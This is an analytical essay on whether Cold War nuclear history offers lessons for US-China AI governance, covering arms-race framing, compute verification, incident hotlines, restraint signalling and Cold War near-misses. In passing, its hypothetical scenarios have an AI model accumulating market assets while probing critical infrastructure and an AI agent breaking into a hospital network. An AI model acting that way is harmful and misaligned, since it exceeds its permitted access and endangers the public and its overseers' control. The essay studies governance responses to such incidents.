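In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and found more through reference lists. Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. These criteria favour writers who think nuclear history has something to teach, so the review is a better guide to how people use the comparison than to how many find it convincing.

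Some works study the 1940s, when scientists and officials tried to control a technology that was just emerging. Others borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races, as MAIM does. Many look to international institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. A newer group treats the safety rules for nuclear power stations as a model for domestic AI regulation. Much of the "nuclear analogy" therefore has little to do with the superpower standoff, and an objection to one use of it may not apply to the others.

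Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. An arms race is a contest over weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that a country might invest in heavily to run factories or treat patients, with no enemy in mind. Scholars accept that there could be an arms race in military AI, but they often prefer the term "technology race" for the wider contest.

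Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of an arms race with the first-mover advantage of a patent race. In this model, competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, whereas strategists often credit parity with stabilizing the nuclear balance. Investing in safety can also raise the overall risk in the model if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

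One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, comes close to arguing that AI lacks the conditions that Cold War stability needed. They compare the failed American plan of 1946, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

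### The "AI cold war" as a narrative

Calling the rivalry a cold war may also change how governments behave. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications published by 2024, along with documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. It traces the phrase "AI Cold War" to a 2018 *Wired* article.

They attribute the narrative's popularity mainly to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national security grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Writers who accept the narrative point out that most AI has both civil and military uses, that it is harder to contain geographically than missiles, and that governments are investing in its military uses. The overlap between civil and military AI gives governments a reason to treat AI as a security problem, but it also makes the Cold War's solutions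 harder to apply.

Critics reply that Americans are exaggerating China's strength, as they did during the Cold War when they feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. Some suspect big American technology firms of promoting the fear to avoid regulation and win government money. He and Heeks themselves object that a story about two superpowers overlooks the European Union, middle powers such as South Korea, and the developing world.

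The charge of exaggeration has become dated. He and Heeks cite a 2024 article that counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, but Stanford's count for 2025 was 50 to 30. They also argue that the world is less two-sided, partly because patent data put the European Union level with China. Patents give some indication of an industry's breadth, but they are a much weaker guide to who can build frontier models, an area in which the United States and China are still ahead of other countries.

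The gravest danger He and Heeks report is that the narrative could become self-fulfilling. In the account they draw on, American talk of an AI contest encourages Beijing to treat AI as a security matter too, which also helps it mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Each country then sees the other's response as proof that it was right to worry. At worst this could end in war, and in the meantime it discourages joint research and makes it harder to agree on rules.

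This is plausible because language, like weapons, can make each side feel threatened and lead it to respond in ways that threaten the other, which is the security dilemma. But He and Heeks do not separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the rivalry it describes. China's government has publicly rejected "new cold war" rhetoric while its armed forces prepare for what they call "intelligentized warfare". One writer in the review suggests comparing AI to the space race, which eventually led to collaboration, but a friendlier metaphor may have little effect if military planning stays the same.

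### The same job with a different object

Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear comparison make too much of the differences. In her view, nuclear history supplies useful concepts, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. None of this requires AI to closely resemble a bomb. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study the history, but Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer likeness. Anyone arguing that a mechanism carries over needs to show that it can do the same job for AI, even though the technology is different.

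Direct communication can work without these conditions. To calm a false alarm or find a way out of a crisis, the two sides need a reliable line, people with authority at both ends, and some reason to believe each other. They do not need weapons that can be counted or told apart from civilian machines. They do not need parity either, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

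Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, which means paying more attention to the effects of a rival's actions than to what it owns. But a state that relies on this approach can respond only after the damage is done. Private ownership also remains a difficulty, because a government can't explain an incident to its rival until it knows what its own companies' systems did.

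It is harder to argue that AI lacks the Cold War's conditions for counting weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. There would be something to count, because large data centres are visible, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated chip industry. Baker (2023), included in Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear verification that worked, if governments focus on things like chips and prepare the methods early.

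Daley is less confident, because the same cluster of chips may serve commercial, scientific and military projects. A monitor who learned enough to rule out a forbidden run could also learn how a laboratory works and how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. Governments would restrict access to protect these secrets, which would leave doubts about cheating, and opponents of the agreement would cite those doubts to demand more access. Better AI tools would not end this cycle, because they would make monitors better at both detecting violations and spying.

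A limit on compute would also lose its effect faster than a limit on missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. Three years after the agreement, a training run just below the limit would achieve what had taken eight times as much compute when the agreement was signed. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without a new training run by letting it reason for longer, and they can copy the model, whereas each additional missile has to be built.

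Cold War missile counts were also incomplete, but planners knew roughly how many warheads it took to destroy a silo, so they could work out whether their own side could still retaliate after an attack. By contrast, nobody knows how many chips it would take to find a submarine. Daley therefore treats compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of strength, and he thinks an agreement to give warning is more feasible than a cap on capabilities.

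The superpowers made a similar compromise over nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev had offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

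## The case that stability has to be built through crisis-management habits

On this third view, the superpowers stayed out of war mainly because they developed habits for handling dangerous moments. If so, it matters less whether AI resembles a missile, because hostile governments can develop such habits around any technology that frightens them both. Having only two main powers and weapons that satellites can photograph may make this easier, but officials still have to build the habits, preferably before a crisis.

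Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, took this view in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (2021). He credits "professionalism" with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of a nuclear war, meaning that they kept up professional contacts despite their hostility. He wants Beijing and Washington to do the same and to cover AI, cyber operations and space. He expects this to be harder for them than it was for Washington and Moscow, whose clearly defined spheres of influence helped them avoid direct confrontation.

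Zhou includes the treaties on long-range missiles and missile defence among the confidence-building measures, but they suit his argument badly because they limited weapons that each side could count. A case for habits "whatever the technology" has to rest on agreements about how to behave and what to report. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the AI talks that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 in this category. The talks don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or include enforcement or verification, but they might stop an accident from escalating. Lawfare notes that governments also find such measures convenient because they are not binding and, in the United States, do not need approval from Congress.

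### A line for AI incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis. Until then, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by Western Union, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argues that Washington and Beijing should have a hotline for AI incidents in place before AI causes a similar crisis. They could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI on the two they already have, a government link from 1998 and a military one from 2008.

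Ruhl gives two examples of when they might use it. In the first, an American drone in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the drone's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that an advanced model from a civilian laboratory in a third country is accumulating assets on global stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to respond together. An ordinary hotline could carry the message about the drone, but the second case also requires people who understand the technical evidence. This is one reason to involve AI companies, as Singer (2026) recommends, with the caution that they have interests of their own.

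Ruhl would add an agreement based on the 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents. That promise also covered warnings of planned missile launches, and he suggests similar notices for major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These notices would require much more than a phone call does, because a notice about a training run reveals something of a laboratory's plans, and a government can send one only if the laboratory has told it about the run.

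Chinese officials have sometimes ignored existing hotlines during a crisis. Ruhl treats this as a further reason to build a shared habit of using them. He may be right, but a new hotline would not create that habit by itself.

### Regular contact before the first crisis

The September summit produced plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking.

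Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose one such habit, a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. American officials would use the agreed definitions to decide whether they had to report it, and the procedures to find out whom to inform. Afterwards, both sides could review why it happened and whether the warning came in time. Without the earlier meetings, officials would have to settle the definitions and procedures while the hospital was offline.

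Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the talks that the US and Chinese militaries have held under a 1998 maritime safety agreement. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides benefit. Under their proposal, a coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. This would partly address the problem that governments may not know what their own companies' systems have done.

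Others want to start more modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the first talks should build a common understanding instead of negotiating specific outcomes. Kelly and Beall describe in *Ahead of Beijing* unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they looked for common ground on loss of control over AI. But contact alone achieves little, and a former American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into energetic airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

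### Rules for autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, has argued for AI confidence-building measures since at least 2020, when he published *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* with Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists four common types: sharing information, allowing inspectors or observers, setting rules for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight.

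Horowitz's best-known proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under that agreement, the American and Soviet navies shared information so that neither would misread the other's movements. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, though only mildly. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, he and Paul Scharre set out how an AI version might work. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave in contested areas, warn each other of deployments there, and consult when something went wrong. They could also mark their drones to show each one's level of autonomy, or keep drones out of certain places.

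Such rules avoid part of the verification problem, because a rival can watch what a drone does without inspecting its code. Watching works less well for an AI agent inside a computer network, where even the agent's owner may struggle to reconstruct what it did. Horowitz also points out that it is hard to convince anyone that a software accident was not deliberate.

Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that no country has an interest in breaking. For example, each country could declare that its autonomous vessels will shoot back but never shoot first. If every country did this, none would have a reason to let its vessels start firing. The rule would still depend on the vessels recognising attacks correctly, since a vessel that mistook a collision for an attack could set off the exchange of fire the rule is meant to prevent.

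Horowitz suggests an agreement that a human must always take part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, even if AI helps detect incoming missiles. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over that decision in November 2024. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign such an agreement, because they may want an automatic response in case an attack kills their leaders. The habit would then be hardest to establish where it mattered most, and it would depend on the same nuclear forces as the deterrence argument.

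### Restraint by one side

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do alone. Like the advocates of MAIM, they worry that a government might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, if it believed a rival's AI threatened its country's survival. They are not sure that AI could give any country that much power. Instead of threatening sabotage, they propose that the United States exercise restraint by showing that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if AI made that easy.

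An aggressive government would promise this as readily as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest adapt signalling models from political science to find out which promises a rival should believe. To illustrate their result with invented numbers, suppose each country would lose 10 in a war now, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive United States but nothing to a restrained one. Washington could try to prove its good intentions by spending money up front. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance too, so Beijing could not infer Washington's intentions from the payment.

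A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better. An aggressive government would gain 50 by breaking its word, so a penalty of 20 would still leave it 30 ahead. If the penalty were above 50, it would do better to keep its word, and Beijing would not need to know which kind of government it faced. Such a large penalty is hard to find. A dominant country might not care about its reputation, and sums that look enormous today could seem trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. Intentions can also change with a new president, or with the temptation of so much power.

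Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, of which these are the main types:

| What the United States could do | Why China might be reassured | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to respect other states' sovereignty | Breaking the promise would harm America's reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Give Congress more say over the first use of force | A president could not easily act alone | A fast strike without soldiers might escape the legal definition of armed conflict |
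| Train AI models to refuse to help threaten a rival's survival | The government would lose a tool for domination | Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and could retrain them |
| Keep many of its AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them | The loss might be too small to matter, or the United States might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an attack | They could not carry out a first strike | Someone might fool their sensors, and other weapons would remain |

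The last two would require the United States to give up an extraordinary amount of control, and Patell and Guest call them speculative. Even modest steps could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were on the way.

American restraint becomes more practical if Beijing is unsure that it is in danger, because Washington then only has to make war look worse than waiting, not prove that it is harmless. Suppose China would lose 10 points in a war and 100 if the United States dominated it. Suppose Beijing also sees a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that such dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, and that Washington would abuse it. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so China would lose 12.5 points on average by waiting, more than it would lose in a war. If American restraint lowered the last chance to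 30 per cent, the average loss would fall to 7.5 points, and Beijing would do better to wait.

Regular contact is also part of this one-sided strategy. Private assurances are easy to give, but regular contact lets officials renew them after a change of government and find out whether the other side believes them. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is not a concession, because the United States would benefit from avoiding the war. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

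### Chinese views of the comparison

Several Chinese analysts draw practical lessons from the Cold War. A publication from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy cites the superpowers' hotlines and confidence-building measures, and recommends small steps over sweeping frameworks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, the centre's deputy director, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos reports in *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026) that the Hong Kong analyst Qiu Zhenhai compares AI safety talks to Cold War arms control.

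Others resist the idea that AI is a weapon. *MAD problem* reports that Chinese experts tend to see it as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, says safety is a mutual interest because an unsafe country endangers everyone else. Even Zhou says China and the United States are not enemies. ChinaTalk describes an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

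None of this rules out the proposals. Lonergan quotes a 2021 official Chinese paper warning that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But Beijing may accept a system for reporting accidents more readily than one that Americans present as a new version of Cold War arms control.

### Guardrails and risk-taking

For over two decades, Zhou writes, military talks between the two countries ran into the same disagreement. The Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, while the Chinese wanted an end to the encounters in what they consider Chinese waters. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep their distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away."

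That answer implies an objection to crisis management in general. If guardrails make a risky activity safer, the side that wants to continue it has less reason to stop and may do more of it. If new rules halve the chance that a close encounter ends in a collision, but the number of encounters doubles, there will be as many collisions as before. Similarly, a government that expects to smooth over an AI accident with a phone call might let its companies test their agents less carefully.

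The objection is strongest against measures that only soften the consequences of an incident. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes these from measures that make a crisis less likely by requiring or forbidding certain behaviour. A rule against dangerous manoeuvres, for example, does not encourage captains to attempt them. AI accidents also differ from naval patrols, because a navy sails near a rival's coast on purpose, whereas no government gains from losing control of an AI agent. A government may still gain from skipping the safety work that prevents such accidents, and a hotline does not remove that temptation. But keeping accidents dangerous to discourage carelessness would not be worth the risk if a single one could start a war.

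### What the weaker side could gain

A country with a lead in AI also has reason to hesitate because its rival might use talks to gain time or information. In discussing a code of conduct for military AI, Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge the risk that a rival will gain time. A country that held back because it trusted its rival to follow the code would be exposed if the rival cheated, and they think democracies are more likely to keep such agreements.

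Lonergan's description of the September talks suggests that measures that do not slow anyone down give nobody time to catch up. For the same reason, they do little to calm an arms race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but he still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues that intense competition makes direct talks essential, even if they are modest at first.

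The worry about information is harder to dismiss, because the conflict between openness and secrecy that hampers inspections (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) also applies to talks. Sharing safety methods could even improve the rival's weapons. If the United States explained how it tests its military drones, Chinese drones might malfunction less often. That would make an accidental clash less likely, but American forces would face a more effective opponent in a war.

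Horowitz and Scharre suggest describing the testing process in general terms and keeping the technical details secret. Horowitz would ideally like an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. He admits it is unclear how this would work technically. Reporting an incident should reveal less than sharing safety methods, but it could still expose how a model failed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

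## Whether the Cold War mechanisms worked or the rivals were lucky

The superpowers may have avoided war only because they were lucky in a series of accidents, any of which could have started one. People who think deterrence carries over to AI, people who think AI lacks the conditions for it, and people who trust crisis-management habits all assume instead that the Cold War had a working system to copy.

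A good system can still need luck. Suppose ten false alarms happen over several decades, and officers and leaders have a 95 per cent chance of catching each one. That is a high success rate for people under such pressure, but the chance of catching all ten is only about 60 per cent. Anyone who wants to copy the Cold War mechanisms needs to know how often they were tested and what got the two sides through each test.

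### Three incidents on one day in 1962

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. The transcript of Kennedy's meeting with his advisers on 27 October shows him looking for a trade that would avoid war, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

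Fear of nuclear war clearly influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and aerial photography gave Kennedy time to think before the missiles were ready. Bipolarity helped less, because Khrushchev knew which country would object to missiles in Cuba but misjudged how strongly. His miscalculation brought the two superpowers close to war, although Waltz thought miscalculation was mainly a danger when there are several great powers.

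The worst day was 27 October, when three incidents happened that neither leader had ordered. In the first, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible for any such attack, but Kennedy decided to wait. Khrushchev's control of his own forces had failed, and Kennedy prevented escalation by using his judgement instead of following the agreed procedure.

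Another U-2, which was collecting air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The U-2 got home before anyone fired. The flight prompted Kennedy's remark about someone not getting the word. Khrushchev wrote to him the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. No mechanism between the two governments helped prevent that mistake, and their messages were too slow to correct it.

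The third incident involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know that the navy was doing this to a nuclear-armed submarine, according to an archive text reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando.

The National Security Archive (2022) has reconstructed what happened when B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired cannon near the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling,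 not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Parts of the Arkhipov story are uncertain. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo and described only a hypothetical captain who dives in panic, believing he is at war. The crew members who confirmed the order did not see the exchange on the tower. The detail about the stairway comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine.

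If the story is broadly right, luck played a large part, because Arkhipov could have been aboard any of the four submarines. Deterrence offered little protection against a captain who believed that the war it was meant to prevent had already started. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, a 2015 paper, argues that without Arkhipov and a few others like him, there might already have been a global nuclear war. But a torpedo would not have made such a war certain. Kennedy would still have had to choose a response, as he did after losing the U-2, and Khrushchev would have had strong reason to tell him that the launch was a mistake.

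### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarms. The system gave Moscow at most 25 minutes' warning of an attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his conclusion.

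The danger in this case came from each side's ability to watch the other's forces, a mechanism that was supposed to reassure them both. The hotline, by then 20 years old, played no part. Deterrence helped indirectly. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. His reasoning was sound, because an American president who fired five would have left almost the whole Soviet arsenal intact to retaliate.

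Petrov's own importance is harder to judge. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article based on archives from the former Soviet bloc, Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected an American attack would have challenged such a quick dismissal. He concludes from their readiness to ignore an expensive new warning system that they did not expect an attack. That is a fair inference about their state of mind. But the officer reporting to them had already called the alarm false, and nobody knows what they would have done if a more obedient officer had reported it as real.

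### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

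The story began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled that a telegram sent from Moscow on 8 or 9 November led him to conclude that his superiors feared a countdown to war. Leonard Perroots, a US air force intelligence chief in Europe at the time, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army in Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. TWZ's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* describes orders for one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment to load nuclear bombs and be ready within 30 minutes.

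A presidential advisory board investigated in 1989, conducting more than 75 interviews, and completed its report in February 1990. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. The National Security Archive (2025) also cites a 1984 Soviet General Staff article complaining that NATO's recent exercises were hard to tell from preparations for a large attack.

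Miles thinks the near miss is a myth, as did Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny before him. His main complaint is that the evidence for Soviet fear comes mostly from Western files and one defector. In the Eastern files he finds little alarm:

- East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation.
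- A Czechoslovak intelligence report gave the exercise barely more than a page.
- RYaN, the Soviet project to detect a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still a research project. Its staff did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had met in emergency session over the airliner.
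- The Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved on to nuclear weapons.

The last point is the strongest, because a government that feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed just as the disguise became useful. Miles also relies on interviews in which former Soviet officials denied any war scare. These deserve less weight, because generals are usually reluctant to admit that an exercise frightened them. The KGB's archives are still largely closed. Miles responds to the Perroots memorandum in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). He argues that alerting a small part of the air force made little sense if Moscow expected nuclear war, and that the reports do not prove that the aircraft carried live weapons.

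The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) quotes a Soviet missile officer who recalled a combat alert, but accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent launch. Some Soviet units probably did go on alert, but the political leadership was probably not considering war.

Perroots worried most that if he had answered the Soviet alert by raising American readiness, Soviet commanders might have raised theirs again. He advised against it because he thought the evidence was too weak. CIA officials later conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences. The two sides also had better protection than in 1962. The White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. Surveillance had misled Moscow in September,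 but in November it was reassuring, because Soviet listeners were monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

If Miles is right, Able Archer can no longer serve as one of the best-known examples of luck. It also can't be counted as a success for the mechanisms, because an exercise that did not frighten the Soviet leadership did not test those mechanisms very hard. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) similarly distinguishes between how dangerous conditions were in 1983 and how likely Able Archer was to trigger a war. He suggests that the Petrov alarm may reveal more about crisis stability, because it gave the Soviet military an actual warning of attack to interpret.

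### What 42 peaceful years can prove

The superpowers avoided nuclear war from the first Soviet test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. This is weak evidence that the risk was low, as a short calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear war in any one year, and assume that it stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of avoiding war for one year is 1 − *p*, so the chance of avoiding it for 42 years is (1 − *p*)^42.

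A common statistical convention is to reject a value of *p* if it would have produced the observed record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives this test satisfies

(1 − *p*)^42 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.069.

The peaceful record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of up to about 7 per cent.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 42 years without one |
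|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 2 per cent, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance of reaching 1991 without one. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 per cent would take about 300 years without nuclear war. The record fits a risk close to zero better than it fits either of these, and it doesn't show that the risk was 7 per cent or that there is a 5 per cent chance it was higher.

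The assumption of constant risk is false, since 1962 was more dangerous than 1972. Dropping it makes the record even less informative about any single year. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the chance was one in three in 1962 and 1 per cent in every other year, the superpowers would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding war for all 42 years. A country could also have had a high risk early on and learned to reduce it, and the record would look the same. The record is also biased if a nuclear war would have left few people to study the question, because historians would then exist mainly in the lucky worlds.

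The absence of a third world war doesn't need a special explanation either. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the years since 1940 have been unusually peaceful, using wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Among the deadliest quarter of these wars, ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Even so, most of the study's simulations with a constant rate of war contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

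In this model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. The chance of going 42 years without one is then about 77 per cent, even if nuclear weapons and hotlines had no effect. They may still have had one, but very large wars are so rare, and vary so much in size, that a real change in the risk could take another century or more to detect.

### Comparing pairs of nuclear states

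Researchers have looked for more evidence by studying every pair of states with nuclear weapons, year by year, instead of only the superpowers. A widely cited earlier study found that two nuclear states are some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined this with methods they considered more suitable and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Nuclear pairs were also not significantly more or less likely to have minor clashes.

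One reason those results can differ so much is that some statistical methods produce an enormous ratio from very little information when a category contains almost no wars. Between 1950 and 1992 there were 624 pair-years of nuclear states, a pair-year being one pair observed for one year. If ordinary pairs went to war once in 1,000 pair-years (an invented figure), there would be a 54 per cent chance of seeing no wars in 624, even if nuclear weapons made no difference. So Bell and Miller's finding undermines the claim that the statistics prove deterrence works, but it cannot show that deterrence fails. India and Pakistan did fight in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

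Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons were more prone to low-level conflict, though not to war. They attribute this to new nuclear powers widening their interests, rather than to the weapons protecting them when they attack stronger neighbours.

Strategists have long suspected that nuclear stability makes lower-level violence more likely. According to this idea, called the stability–instability paradox, two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war feel safer fighting a conventional one. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea in 1956, and American planners feared that secure arsenals on both sides would free the Soviet army to invade Western Europe.

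Kroenig and Trager's unpublished draft *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015) models the logic as a game. Either state may start a conventional war, and if one does, both decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. If either arsenal is vulnerable, both sides are tempted to strike first, and both can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. When both arsenals are secure, that fear disappears, and a dissatisfied state may decide that a limited war is worth fighting. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that some other models predict the reverse, including some in which a conventional war can turn nuclear by chance instead of by choice.

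Kroenig and Trager tested the idea on the 624 pair-years. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which is a low bar for second-strike capability. They counted 46 disputes, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 per cent of years, and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, they reported that stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 per cent.

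That figure describes a rise from about 0.05 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent for an average pair, and the uncertainty ranges around the two estimates are wide and overlap heavily. The result also held without the main nuclear rivals, including the United States and the Soviet Union. This suggests that those rivals did not create the pattern, but also means that much of the evidence comes from pairs quite unlike the superpowers. At most 43 of the 624 pair-years belong to the superpowers themselves.

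Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through proxies. They added a measure of such conflict to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This fits the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow armed opposite sides in Angola and Afghanistan without fighting each other. Nuclear states also tend to be powerful countries able to take part in distant wars, so the weapons may not be the whole cause. Still, if the United States and China did achieve a stable balance in AI, cyberattacks and proxy fighting between them could increase.

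### One rivalry with many possible causes

The Cold War shows that two hostile superpowers can avoid fighting each other directly for four decades, despite serious accidents, but not how likely that outcome was. Studying other pairs of nuclear states helps only a little, because most were allies or much less evenly matched than the superpowers, and none divided the rest of the world into opposing blocs in the same way.

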